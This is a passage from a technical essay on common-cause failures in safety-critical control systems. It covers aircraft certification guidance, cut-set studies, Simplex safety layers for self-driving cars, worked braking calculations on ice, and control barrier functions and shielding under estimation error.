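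Regulators from Brazil, Europe, the United States and Canada found this insufficient for addressing mistakes made during development. Their meetings from 2022 to 2025 led to the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*. These mistakes are already present in the certified aircraft but have no effect until a combination of conditions occurs that the designers probably did not anticipate. Ariane 5's unprotected conversion is an example from outside aviation.

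The regulators recommend a separate assessment for such errors, which can be done with fault trees that use errors instead of broken parts and omit probabilities. They add that working down from each catastrophe will probably miss some shared resources, so analysts should also work upwards from the resources. In the car, an analyst working down from the crash may reach "planner loses power" on one branch and "brake controller loses power" on another without noticing that the same battery powers both. The analyst would find the shared battery by also listing what each power source supplies.

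Two more recommendations apply well beyond aircraft. Analysts should list every weakness before considering what protects against it, so that they don't leave one out because they are optimistic about the protection. They should also choose the level of detail carefully, since a coarse diagram can't show shared parts. The Certification Management Team concedes that the assessment is inherently subjective and depends on experienced judgement. Two competent teams could therefore produce different lists, which is a reason to have people outside the design team check the result.

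### Letting software search for cut sets

Listing cut sets by hand is impractical for all but small systems. Engineers can instead use the modelling language AltaRica to describe how each component can fail and how its failure affects its neighbours. Software then works out the minimal cut sets from that description. *Integration of Commonalities in the Paradigm of Model-Based Safety Analysis in Aerospace* (Lanzani, Uliano and Scattolini, 2024) uses AltaRica to compare two designs for an aircraft's flight control system, one with two flight computers and one with three. Each component in the model can either lose its output or produce a wrong one.

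The software found 2,808 minimal cut sets for a complete loss of flight data in the two-computer design and 9,896 in the three-computer design. The safety case relies on failures in the same cut set being independent, so the researchers made independence a requirement for every pair of failures that shared a cut set. The two-computer design had 657 of these pairs and the three-computer design had 1,607.

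They then ranked the pairs by the size of the smallest cut set containing each one. A pair that forms a cut set by itself is urgent, because a common cause would make it a single point of failure. The three-computer design had 950 more pairs to check than the two-computer design, but slightly fewer urgent ones (601 rather than 628).

The results also show that redundancy can create a common ancestor. The two-computer design had two single points of failure that could send wrong data to the controls. Adding a third computer removed both but introduced three that could cut off the data, because one set of sensors supplied two of the three computers. Bad data from that set makes both computers stop sending data, much as Ariane 5's two inertial units did. A second program calculated the minimum number of analogue-to-digital converters the sensors could share without creating another single point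 of failure, which was four for one design and six for the other.

To help analysts set priorities, Lanzani and colleagues also flag whether the two components in a pair do the same job and whether they fail in the same way. About 87 per cent of pairs in both designs do different jobs, and the researchers see no reason to suspect a common cause for these. They present this as an early guide, not proof. It would be a poor guide for a primary controller and its fallback. A freezing night affects both a camera and a set of tyres, even though they do different jobs. Components that fail in different ways can also have a common cause, since dense fog can leave a lidar with no reading and give a camera-based network a wrong one.

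*Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) is a larger study, of the brakes on a hypothetical airliner with eight main wheels. The brakes can draw on two hydraulic circuits and an accumulator, which holds an emergency reserve of pressure. The researchers modelled five versions of the design and used xSAP, a tool that adds faults to a model of a working system, to build the fault trees. Of the 3,150 fault-tree calculations they started, 3,089 finished within the ten-hour limit.

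In the final version, no single fault caused the loss of all wheel braking, but six pairs of faults, 627 sets of three and 629 sets of four did. The search for sets of five ran out of time. *Efficient Anytime Techniques for Model-Based Safety Analysis* describes this difficulty with scale as a general problem of the available methods. It matters less here because a search for common causes starts with the smallest sets.

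Checks on the brake model also exposed a mistake in the industry document the example came from. The document reported that, in one version of the design, the accumulator was placed where a fault in it could apply the brakes unintentionally. It did not report that an earlier version had the same problem.

These tools can miss shared hardware. Two versions had identical fault trees, although one had two separate control units and the other put both in a single box. The model did not include failure of the box, so the box appeared in no cut set. Bozzano and colleagues noted that the shared box could, in very rare situations, make the two units fail together, and left this possibility to a later analysis of physical location.

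The faults in the brake model all belong to components such as pumps, valves and sensors, so conditions outside the aircraft, such as an icy runway, cannot appear in any of its cut sets. For the software to find common-mode assumption failures involving ice, an analyst has to add ice to the model as an event, with arrows to everything it affects. Someone has to think of each event, but the software can then combine them faster and more completely than a person could.

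### Perception Simplex

A safety proof for self-driving cars also uses the dependency graph to determine what a safety layer may use from a learned driving system. The proof extends *Perception Simplex*, in which a verified lidar detector checks for obstacles that the learned system has missed and stops the car if necessary. Bansal and colleagues chose to address missed obstacles after reviewing four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In each, the driving system had failed to detect the obstacle or had disregarded it.

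The lidar detector is simple because it doesn't identify anything. To avoid a collision, a car needs to know which space is occupied, but not whether a lorry or a hedge is there. The detector provably finds any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy y ≥ ax + b, where a and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm. With the invented values a = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, it would always find an obstacle half a metre tall within 40 metres. Engineers can use that distance and the car's braking ability to calculate a maximum safe speed, so the safety guarantee depends on the braking figure.

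The drawback is that the safety layer is too cautious. It has no information about where the lanes are, so it may make an emergency stop for a vehicle parked safely to one side.

### What a safety layer may borrow

*Synergistic Simplex* lets the safety layer and the learned layer exchange information. If the safety layer rejects an action, it sends the learned layer the limits that the action broke, and the learned layer can propose another. The fallback acts only if the new proposal is also unsafe. The safety layer can also use the learned system's estimate of the lanes. It then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores anything farther away.

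Designers normally keep learned outputs out of a safety layer, because a fault could travel with them. Bansal and colleagues set out when borrowing is acceptable. Their graph has a node for each function, and a fault passes along each arrow with some probability. The graph contains no loops, and all its paths end at one function, such as the planner. They then classify every learned function by its relation to the learned obstacle detector, which is the function that the safety layer checks:

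| Class | Path in the graph | May the safety layer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | None between the function and the obstacle detector, in either direction | Yes |
| Upstream | From the function to the obstacle detector | No |
| Downstream | From the obstacle detector to the function | Not in this design |

The ban on upstream functions prevents one fault from affecting both the learned detector and the safety layer. If both use the output of the same preprocessing step, a fault in that step can cause the detector to miss an obstacle and also give bad input to the safety layer, which should catch the miss. The original design rules this out, so the theorem on upstream functions forbids the link. Using a downstream function would create a loop in the graph, which the analysis does not cover.

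*Perception Simplex* treats lane detection as an independent function. For such functions, the paper proves that if the obstacle detector fails while lane detection works, the missed obstacle has zero probability of causing a planning error.

The researchers also work out what happens when lane and obstacle faults occur together. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault reaches the planner directly, f₂ the probability that an obstacle fault does so when nothing blocks it, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. The planner then goes wrong with probability f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ if there is no safety layer, f₁ under *Perception Simplex* and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ under *Synergistic Simplex*. If f₁ is 0.1, f₂ is 0.5 and f₃ is 0.4, these probabilities are 55, 10 and 28 per cent. *Synergistic Simplex* gives up part of the protection in this situation because its safety layer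 reuses the lane estimate, which the researchers accept in return for fewer needless stops.

The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, and a learned driving system called TransFuser++. They imitated a missed obstacle by recording the system's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned system crashed in all ten runs, while both safety designs stopped in time in every run. When the obstacle was beside the lane, none of the systems crashed, but *Perception Simplex* finished the route in one run out of ten and the version that used lane estimates finished in seven.

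TransFuser++ could not accept limits from the safety layer, so the researchers tested that link in another simulator, nuPlan, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs. They therefore never tested the two links together in one car.

### When independent functions have a common ancestor

The definition of independence does not account for common ancestors, so lane detection and obstacle detection count as independent even though they share sensors. In the CARLA tests they also shared a network trained end to end, and a fault in the shared part of that network can corrupt both.

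Suppose we add the shared part to the graph, and a fault there corrupts lane detection with probability g₁ and obstacle detection with probability g₂. If each arrow passes on faults independently, as the paper's formulas assume, the missed obstacle gets past the safety layer and reaches the planner with probability g₁g₂f₂f₃, which is above zero whenever all four factors are. Under the theorem on upstream functions, the safety layer may not use the shared part's output directly, for this reason. But the definition still allows the same fault to reach the safety layer through lane detection.

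Two of the paper's assumptions exclude this case. The researchers assume that no sensor fails, leaving such failures to other methods, and that lane detection is correct in the scenarios they tested. All the CARLA runs took place in daylight and clear weather, and the replayed commands imitated only missed obstacles. The results are good evidence that lane estimates prevent needless stops, but the experiments didn't test what happens when one cause disrupts both functions.

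Bansal and colleagues defend the design by arguing that *Perception Simplex* guarantees safety only when obstacle detection is the sole fault, so lane errors were never covered. A car that misjudges its lane can drift into oncoming traffic whatever its safety layer does, so it needs correct lane detection anyway. They compare lane detection to the brakes, which every design of this kind assumes will work.

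This is a correct defence of the theorem, because *Synergistic Simplex* preserves every guarantee of *Perception Simplex*. The comparison with brakes is less convincing, because worn brakes don't cause a network to overlook a lorry. A fault in the shared part of the network could make it both overlook a lorry and place the lane boundary a metre to one side. *Perception Simplex* would still stop, since it ignores lanes. *Synergistic Simplex* could place the lorry in the next lane and only release the throttle. The researchers write that faulty lane detection introduces no new failure modes relative to the older design. That is true of the guarantees, but the newer design could fail to stop for a lorry that the older one would stop for.

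To decide whether the safety layer can use a function, designers can list the ancestors it shares with the detector being checked, name the events that could disrupt each one, and reject the function if a plausible event could corrupt both it and the detector. This rule would reject the lane detector in the CARLA tests, because any network could plausibly encounter an unfamiliar scene. A stricter rule that rejected every function with a shared ancestor would exclude everything, since all the functions in a car share a battery.

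### An assumption table for a car

The table below applies the procedure to an invented car. Its planner is a neural network that uses camera and lidar data and was trained on recorded drives and simulator data. The monitor runs a geometric algorithm on the same lidar data to find obstacles, then compares their distance with the car's stopping distance. The fallback controller applies the brakes fully. The last column lists the components with at least one false assumption. Whether the car then crashes depends on its speed and the distance it has left.

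| Class | Planner assumes | Monitor assumes | Fallback assumes | Possible event | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Lenses are clear and lidar beams return | Lidar beams return from every obstacle | Nothing | Dense fog | Planner, monitor |
| State estimate | Speed reading is accurate | Speed reading is accurate | Nothing | A garage fits larger tyres, so the speed reads low | Planner, monitor |
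| Physical parameters | Roads grip as they did in training | Full braking gives 8 m/s² | Full braking gives 8 m/s² | Ice | All three |
| Disturbance bounds | Slopes resemble those in training | Downhill slope is at most 5 per cent | Downhill slope is at most 5 per cent | A detour down a steep hill | All three |
| Actuators | Brakes respond as they did in training | Full pressure builds within 0.2 seconds | Full pressure builds within 0.2 seconds | A brake fluid leak | All three |
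| Timing and power | New commands arrive ten times a second | Checks run ten times a second | The brake command arrives at once | A voltage drop restarts the shared computer | All three |
| Training data and simulator | Recordings include every common kind of obstacle | Detection settings from the same recordings suit every obstacle | Braking tests in the simulator match the real car | A new type of very low trailer | Planner, monitor |
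| Requirements | Other drivers keep to their side | Obstacles stand still or move away | Stopping prevents a collision | A car coming the wrong way | All three |

The assessor should also read the event column from top to bottom, because one event can affect several rows. A freezing night appears here only as ice, but it can also put frost on the lenses and weaken the battery enough that the computer restarts.

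## Working out how one event defeats both controllers

For a car with an emergency brake, a little algebra shows whether an event that makes several assumptions false will cause a crash, and how much error the monitor's safety margin can absorb.

### Stopping for a stalled lorry

A car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a lorry pulls out across the road ahead. The planner predicts that the lorry will clear the lane in time, so it maintains the car's speed and plans to brake at the last moment if the lorry stalls. The fallback is again a full-force emergency brake.

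The tyres can slow the car with a force of at most μmg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, m is the car's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). The maximum deceleration is therefore μg. Each metre of full braking reduces the square of the speed by 2μg, so a car travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop. If it starts braking at a shorter distance d from the lorry, it hits the lorry at a speed of √(v² − 2μgd).

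The planner, the monitor and the emergency brake all assume that μ is 0.7, which gives a stopping distance of 16.4 metres. The monitor adds a margin of 5 metres and hands over to the emergency brake at 21.4 metres. If the lorry stalls on a dry road, the car stops with 5 metres to spare. These figures ignore the time the brakes take to build up pressure. A delay of 0.2 seconds would use up 3 of the 5 metres.

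### Ice, a wrong range and weak brakes

On ice with μ = 0.15, the car needs 76.5 metres to stop. The monitor still hands over at 21.4 metres because its formula uses μ = 0.7. The emergency brake comes on at once, as designed, but the car hits the lorry at about 12.7 m/s, having lost only 28 per cent of its kinetic energy. The planner had not slowed the car earlier because it had also calculated a stopping distance of 16.4 metres.

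A larger fixed margin would be of limited help, because the error in the stopping distance, (v²/2g)(1/0.15 − 1/0.7), grows with the square of the speed while the margin stays the same. With a margin of 5 metres, the monitor's rule is safe on this ice only below 4.3 m/s, or about 16 km/h.

Suppose the road is dry but the planner and the monitor share a range estimate that is 8 metres too long. The monitor hands over when the estimate falls to 21.4 metres, when the lorry is actually 13.4 metres away. The emergency brake works perfectly, but the car still hits the lorry at about 6.4 m/s. Without the monitor, the planner would have waited until the estimate fell to 16.4 metres, and the car would have hit the lorry at about 10.5 m/s.

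Finally, suppose the range is correct and the road is dry, but a leak halves the braking force. Deceleration falls from 6.9 to 3.4 m/s², and stopping distance doubles to 32.8 metres. After a handover at 21.4 metres, the car hits the lorry at √(225 − 6.87 × 21.4), or about 8.8 m/s. The planner uses the same brakes, so braking at 16.4 metres would not have stopped the car in time either.

| Event | Distance needed to stop | True distance at handover | Impact speed | What the 5-metre margin can absorb |
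|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice, μ = 0.15 | 76.5 m | 21.4 m | 12.7 m/s | Friction down to 0.54 |
| Range reads 8 m too long | 16.4 m | 13.4 m | 6.4 m/s | Range errors up to 5 m |
| Brakes deliver half their force | 32.8 m | 21.4 m | 8.8 m/s | Force down to 77 per cent |

The last column considers each error alone, but the same 5-metre margin has to cover all of them. Suppose heavy rain lowers the friction to 0.6 and also makes the measured range 3 metres too long. The margin would cover either error alone, but with both, the car has 18.4 metres in which to stop and needs 19.1, so it hits the lorry at about 2.9 m/s.

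Other combinations do no extra harm. Brakes at half force can still slow the car at 3.4 m/s², but ice with μ = 0.15 limits deceleration to 1.5 m/s², so the leak makes no difference there. An assessor therefore has to calculate each plausible combination, because adding up the separate effects can overstate or understate the combined effect.

### From a switch to a safety filter

Many newer systems replace the abrupt switch with a *safety filter*, which changes the primary controller's commands only as much as safety requires. The filter relies on a function h of the state x, chosen so that h(x) ≥ 0 marks the safe states. For the car, a natural choice is

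h = d − v²/(2μ₀g),

where μ₀ is the assumed friction of 0.7. This is the number of metres the car would have left after an emergency stop.

Engineers call h a *control barrier function* if some available command can always keep it from falling too fast. A common form of the condition is dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant. This lets h fall quickly when it is large but not at all when it reaches zero, so the system never leaves the safe set. At each step, the filter selects, from the commands that satisfy the condition, the one closest to the primary controller's command.

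For the car, the condition requires a braking deceleration of at least μ₀g(1 − αh/v). If α is 1 per second, the filter starts to brake 31.4 metres from the lorry and brakes harder as h shrinks. The filter brakes earlier and more smoothly than the switch, but it relies on the same μ₀. Even if the filter used all the grip on the ice from 31.4 metres onwards, the car would hit the lorry at about 11.5 m/s.

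The filter also needs the true state x but has only an estimate x̂. Suppose that h changes by at most L for each unit of error in the state, and that the error is never larger than ε. Then

h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − L‖x − x̂‖ ≥ h(x̂) − Lε.

If the filter keeps h(x̂) at or above Lε, where L is a Lipschitz constant, then h(x) is at least zero and the true state is safe.

In the car, h changes by 1 metre for each metre of range error, so the monitor's 5-metre margin covers Lε for range errors of up to 5 metres. Speed errors affect h more. At 15 m/s, underestimating the speed by 1 m/s makes h about 2.2 metres too large, because the car takes 2.2 seconds to stop and the extra metre per second adds up over that time.

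A filter that predicts the fallback's path needs a margin for the whole prediction. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) simulates the fallback from the estimated state and requires h to stay above a margin along the entire path. Their general bound on the error grows exponentially with the length of the prediction. At a growth rate of 1 per second, the bound reaches about 20 times the initial error after three seconds. They warn that this bound may be impractical for some systems and derive tighter ones for linear systems.

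Their fallback also acts on the estimated state, so an error in the estimate makes it issue the wrong command. They treat the difference between the wrong command and the right one as a disturbance, and require a fallback that can withstand it. In a simulated spacecraft with a spin limit of 0.1 radians per second and an initial estimation error of up to 0.02, the standard filter let the spin exceed the limit, but the filter with margins did not. The proof requires a valid bound on the estimation error. For the spacecraft, they assumed a bound that shrank over time from 0.02 to 0.003.

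### When the faulty estimator also supplies the error bound

The inequality above holds only if ε is at least as large as the real error. Taking ε from the estimator's own uncertainty calculation does not guarantee this. A *Kalman filter*, the standard method of state estimation, combines a model's predictions with sensor readings and also calculates how uncertain its estimate is. It bases this uncertainty on the model and on noise levels that engineers entered in advance, because it has no access to the true state and so cannot measure its actual error.

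Suppose the car's range estimator averages ten readings and treats each as having an independent random error of about 1 metre. The calculated error of the average is 1/√10, or 0.32 metres, and tripling it gives an ε of 0.95 metres, which seems cautious. If a fault adds 8 metres to every reading, the average is 8 metres too long, but ε is still 0.95 metres because the calculation assumes that errors are independent and tend to cancel out. Averaging a hundred readings would reduce ε to 0.3 metres and leave the 8-metre error unchanged.

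A monitor that uses this ε as its margin hands over when the estimated distance is 17.3 metres. The true distance is then 9.3 metres, and the car hits the lorry at about 9.8 m/s, compared with 6.4 m/s under the fixed 5-metre margin. Using the estimator's own figure delayed the handover in a situation that required an earlier one.

In a dependency graph, arrows run from the faulty estimator to both x̂ and ε. The margin is meant to protect against errors in x̂, so ε needs a source that the same fault cannot affect, such as a comparison with another sensor or a physical limit. Even the fixed 5 metres rests on a judgement about how large errors can get, and the assessor should record the basis for that judgement.

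### How well the margins work

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) proposes a filter that engineers can build without knowing ε. It adds a term that makes the barrier condition stricter wherever commands strongly affect h. The system then stays within the original safe set when errors are small, and within an enlarged set that includes some unsafe states when they are larger. Engineers still need ε to work out which guarantee they have, but the filter's design no longer depends on their estimate of it.

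They treat actuator errors the same way. One version of the extra term is γ₁y + γ₂y², where y measures how strongly a command affects h, and the engineer chooses γ₁ and γ₂. If the actuator's error D is no larger than γ₁, the safe set holds. Otherwise, with the barrier condition used above, h can fall as low as −(D − γ₁)²/(4γ₂α). Brakes at half force fall short by D = 3.4 m/s², so with γ₁, γ₂ and α all set to 1, h could fall to about −1.5 metres.

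An emergency brake cannot use this result for weak brakes. At 15 m/s and h = 0, the filter with these settings would require a deceleration of about 10 m/s², and the tyres can provide only 6.9 m/s². Nanayakkara and colleagues guarantee that a filter of their kind exists wherever an ordinary barrier function does, provided that commands have no limits. A fallback that already brakes as hard as it can cannot respond by braking harder, so the extra caution has to come earlier.

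Rober, Jia and How (2026) give the best comparison of these methods in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*. They simulated 1,000 flights per method of a four-rotor drone that had to pass an obstacle while its state estimate was biased. With the standard filter, the drone collided in 0.1 per cent of flights when the error parameter was 0.1 and in 17.7 per cent when it was 0.3. At 0.3, two fixed settings of the filter from Nanayakkara and colleagues reduced the rate to 15.5 and 3.8 per cent, and a version that adjusts its settings during flight reduced it to 15.7 per cent.

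Three methods had no collisions. One was an existing filter that searches for a single command that is safe in every state the drone might be in. With this filter, the drone can hesitate in front of an obstacle because some of the possible states require steering left and others require steering right. Two per cent of its flights ran out of time, and each step took 45 milliseconds to compute. The other two methods were new. The first allows for the worst case only in the part of the barrier condition that doesn't depend on the command, which avoids most of the hesitation and takes 2.3 milliseconds per step. The second trains a neural network to imitate the first, then fine-tunes it on simulated flights. It takes 0.57 milliseconds per step but has no formal guarantee.

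Rober and colleagues also tested the network version on a robot dog whose estimate of how far it had walked was up to 18 per cent too low. They added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot avoided both obstacles in seven of ten runs with the standard filter and in all ten with the new one. Some of the standard filter's collisions happened because the robot was further along its path than estimated, which is the same mistake as the car's range reading being too long.

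Ten runs are too few to establish a failure rate, but the drone results leave little doubt that a well-chosen margin works. In all these tests, though, the researchers knew how large the errors could be. They drew the drone's errors from within the stated bound and set the robot's bound to cover both the drift and the added error. The tests therefore show how a filter can perform when ε is correct, but not when it is too small.

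### Errors in the plant model

A margin for state errors does not cover a wrong model of the car. Hobbs and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to add a disturbance w to the model and specify the set W of values it may take. Abate and Coogan (2020), in *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances*, assume a fallback that stays within its safe region for every w in W. At runtime, their filter computes a box containing every state the fallback could reach and uses it to check that the fallback can still return to that region.

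For the car, W might include downhill slopes of up to 5 per cent, which lengthen the stopping distance from 16.4 to 17.6 metres. The guarantee does not apply to steeper hills, which lie outside W. A larger W covers more events but leaves fewer states from which the fallback is certain to succeed. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that making a fallback robust will probably shrink its safe set, and compensates by predicting which other states would still allow the fallback to reach that set.

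The closest published parallel to the ice example is a simulated drone 59 per cent heavier than its model, described in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026). The drone had to approach a wall without getting too close, sinking too low or tilting too far, and its fallback was to apply full thrust. A filter that predicted the fallback's path with the lighter model intervened late, and the drone sank below its minimum height. The filter relied on a climb that the heavier drone could not achieve, just as the car's monitor relied on braking that the ice did not allow.

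Their own filter estimates six physical parameters in flight, including the mass, and uses the current estimates to recalculate the fallback's path. It subtracts a margin equal to L times the largest possible gap between the predicted path and the true one. This margin shrinks as the estimates improve. The drone stayed within its limits.

The filter still has assumptions that one event could falsify. Each parameter must lie within limits known in advance, and the fallback must work for every value within those limits. The estimates also come from measured states and commands, so a sensor fault could corrupt both the estimated mass and the margin. In a car, gentle braking also gives little information about the road's grip.

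### Checking the fallback while the system runs

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which a monitor checks each plan the fallback produces, so neither controller has to be verified in advance and both can even be wrong.

At each step, the primary proposes a command, and the fallback adds further commands meant to bring the system to safety. The monitor simulates the whole sequence with the plant model. If every predicted state is safe, and the system would remain safe indefinitely afterwards, the monitor stores the sequence and carries out its first command. Otherwise it discards the proposal and continues with the last sequence it approved.

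The system starts with a safe sequence in storage, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe one, so there is always a safe sequence to follow, whatever the two controllers produce. This safety proof assumes that the monitor is correct, meaning that it accepts a sequence only if the sequence is safe for every allowed disturbance.

Black-Box Simplex performed well with controllers that make mistakes. In a simulation of three F-16s on converging courses, a collision-avoidance system built from neural networks let two aircraft come within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet, and with fifteen aircraft it was 1,500.5 feet. The monitor can also allow for uncertainty. For seven simulated robots, it needed about 1.5 milliseconds to calculate where they could end up if their positions and velocities were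 each off by up to 0.1, and about 2 milliseconds if small disturbances affected every step.

In the simulation with fifteen aircraft, the smallest separation was only six inches above the required 1,500 feet. The margin could be this small because the monitor's predictions used the same model as the simulated aircraft. A real F-16 that rolled slightly more slowly than the model could have broken the limit. It would still have been well clear of the 500 feet that counts as a near collision, but that margin came from the designers' choice of limit rather than from the monitor.

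In the car example, the monitor's simulation predicts a collision if a coding error makes the fallback controller *command* only half the available braking, so the monitor rejects the plan in time. But if a leak makes the brakes *deliver* only half, the simulation still predicts a safe stop and the monitor approves the plan. On ice, a monitor without a margin would keep approving the planner's proposals until the lorry was about 16.4 metres away, and the car would then hit it at about 13.3 m/s.

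Mehmood and colleagues state that checks of this kind need an accurate model, but they do not consider this overly burdensome because conventional proofs made in advance need one too. That is a fair reply to the objection that Black-Box Simplex adds a new assumption. But the method also makes safety depend almost entirely on the monitor, whose checks rely on one model. If the planner uses the same model, whether engineers wrote it or a network learned it from recordings, an event that falsifies the model affects the planner and the monitor at once.

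### The timing of a joint failure

The three events in the car example also differ in when things go wrong, which determines what could have prevented the crash. A *simultaneous failure* disables both controllers at once and leaves no good moment to switch. Suppose the road is dry except for a patch of ice that begins 30 metres before the lorry. Once the tyres reach the ice at 15 m/s, even immediate full braking leads to an impact at about 11.7 m/s. Only detecting the ice in advance could help, not a faster monitor. Ariane 5's inertial units also failed this way.

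In a *late handover*, the fallback could have prevented the crash if the monitor had detected the problem and switched earlier. If the whole road is icy, the emergency brake has to start 76.5 metres from the lorry, so the handover at 21.4 metres comes 3.7 seconds too late. The handover is about 0.8 seconds late with the weak brakes and 0.2 seconds late with the wrong range.

Detecting a slippery road also takes time. Spotorno and colleagues list the change from dry to slippery road among the transitions that a single model for all conditions may detect late. They suggest measuring the detection delay and any violations of braking limits. At 15 m/s, a delay of a third of a second uses up the entire 5-metre margin.

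A *latent fault* is already present in the fallback but stays hidden until the switch. The leak in the brakes could be months old. In ordinary driving, the planner slows the car at perhaps 2 m/s², which takes 29 per cent of the full braking force. After the leak, the software presses the brakes harder, at 58 per cent, to slow the car at the same rate. Passengers notice nothing, and the car completes every journey until the emergency brake needs more force than the leaking brakes can supply. The gap in the Air France 447 pilots' training was also latent.

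One event can fit more than one of these patterns. The leak was latent for months and then also made the handover late. The car's log could mislead an investigator because it would show the planner and the fallback failing within seconds of each other. To tell whether the fault was old or new, the investigator would have to look back to the day the software began pressing the brakes twice as hard.

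## Checking controllers learned from the same data or simulator

An assessor has to infer a learned controller's assumptions from its training. Two learned components in the same system can share an assumption that nobody wrote down, so the assessor has to compare how they were trained.

Many learned controllers are trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts its *policy*, the rule that selects an action in each state. The fallback can also be a learned policy, and the monitor can use a learned model of the plant.

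### Three ways learning creates shared assumptions

Engineers can fit a plant model to recordings of the system, train the primary controller in it, and then use the same model in the monitor to predict whether the fallback could still recover. If the model overestimates braking force, the primary learns to brake late, and the monitor allows this because the same error makes it overestimate the fallback's ability to recover.

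Two controllers can also share a simulator. Suppose one team trains a planner and another trains a fallback that steers around obstacles. They use separate networks and rewards, but the tyres in their common simulator never lose grip in a bend. Both policies will learn to corner faster than a real car can, and tests in that simulator will not reveal the problem.

Finally, both networks can lack the same rare situation in their training data. Suppose a lorry lies on its side across the road on one drive in 100,000, and a company has recorded 50,000 drives. The chance that the recordings contain no such lorry is 0.99999^50,000, or about 61 per cent. If both networks learn only from these recordings, any situation missing from them is missing from the training of both. If a second company independently records another 50,000 drives for the fallback, the chance that both sets lack the lorry falls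 to 37 per cent, which is still high because the situation is rare everywhere. If both fleets drive only in a warm city, neither set will contain snow, however many drives they record.

Learned monitors have the same weakness. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a monitor that takes the same inputs as the learned component, predicts how risky the component's output is, and can trigger a switch to another system. If the monitor and the component were trained on the same recordings, both could miss a danger that those recordings don't contain.

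### Shielding with a Gaussian process

In reinforcement learning, *shielding* means using a monitor to replace a policy's unsafe actions with safe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) describes a shield for systems whose equations of motion are unknown. The shield relies on a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts from past examples and calculates how uncertain each prediction is.

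The monitor uses this model for the usual test, simulating the primary's proposed action followed by a fixed number of fallback steps (20 by default). Each predicted state is an ellipsoid, a region that should contain the true state with very high probability. If every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one is also within the fallback's invariant set, the monitor allows the primary's action. Otherwise, the fallback acts.

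The primary also trains in this model, in simulated runs of 16 steps where dangerous mistakes do no harm. The method refits the model as real experience accumulates. An error in the model can therefore cause the primary to learn a dangerous action and the monitor to approve it.

Goodall assumes that engineers already have a simple linear fallback, its invariant set, the size of the sensor noise and a bound on disturbances, so the fallback does not come from the learned model. In most of the experiments, the fallback came from a linearised version of the simulator's own equations. Its designer therefore knew the dynamics exactly, while the primary and the monitor had to learn them. A designer working on a real plant would not know the dynamics exactly.

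The main safety theorem uses the usual Simplex assumptions about the fallback and its invariant set. If the monitor also approves an action only when the risk of failing to recover is at most ε_t, the risk over a run is at most the sum of the ε_t. If ε_t is 0.0001 at every step, a run of 200 steps is safe with probability at least 98 per cent.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the ellipsoids can establish that risk. The system must respond smoothly to small changes, and the predicted states must roughly follow a bell curve. The model must also be *well calibrated*, meaning its real error stays within a fixed multiple of its calculated uncertainty.

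Goodall tested the method on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs for each, and found no safety violations at the end of training. A rival method that only penalised violations was never safe in four of the tasks. The shield allowed some violations early in training, before the model was well calibrated. In one task, a hopping robot, the invariant set was so small that the monitor intervened at every step, so the perfect safety record there was due entirely to the fallback.

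### When the dynamics change after fitting

The experiments kept each system's dynamics fixed, but the mathematics shows what a change would do. For a new input, the Gaussian process calculates the variance of its prediction as

σ² = k\*\* − k\*ᵀ(K + σₑ²I)⁻¹k\*.

k\*\* is the variance before the model has any data, k\* measures how similar the new input is to each training input, K measures how similar the training inputs are to one another, and σₑ² is the noise variance. Once engineers have fitted the model's settings, no term in this formula depends on the measured outcomes, so the uncertainty reflects how much data the model has near the new input, whether or not those data still describe the plant.

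Suppose the model started with an uncertainty of 3 m/s² and learned from 100 measurements of full braking at 15 m/s on a dry road, each with a random error of 0.5 m/s². It now predicts a deceleration of 6.87 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s². On ice, the speed and brake command are the same, so the prediction and uncertainty are too. The true deceleration is 1.47 m/s², more than 100 standard deviations away. A monitor that allowed for four standard deviations would switch to the fallback only about half a metre earlier than one with no margin.

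Refitting the model would not correct this quickly. After ten measurements on ice, the prediction falls only to 6.38 m/s², and the standard deviation shrinks slightly because there are now 110 measurements. If the method also re-estimates the noise, the standard deviation rises but stays below 0.2 m/s², while the prediction is still wrong by 4.9 m/s². The model needs an input that differs between ice and dry road, or a rule for discarding old data.

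| Part | Source | After the road turns icy |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Practice inside the learned model | Brakes as late as on a dry road |
| Monitor's prediction | The same learned model | Predicts dry-road braking, with unchanged uncertainty |
| Fallback | Equations available in advance | Gives the same commands, with less effect |
| Invariant set | The same equations, plus noise and disturbance bounds | The car may leave it |
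| Noise and disturbance bounds | Available in advance | The loss of grip may exceed the disturbance bound |

Using both a learned model and equations helps when only one of them is wrong, but ice makes both wrong. If the learned model is wrong because it has too little data, the fallback still works inside its invariant set, although the monitor may switch to it too late. If the equations are wrong but the learned model fits the real plant, the monitor can predict that the fallback will fail to reach the set. It cannot check whether the fallback would stay there indefinitely, because it predicts only a fixed number of steps ahead.

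### Learning the fallback as well

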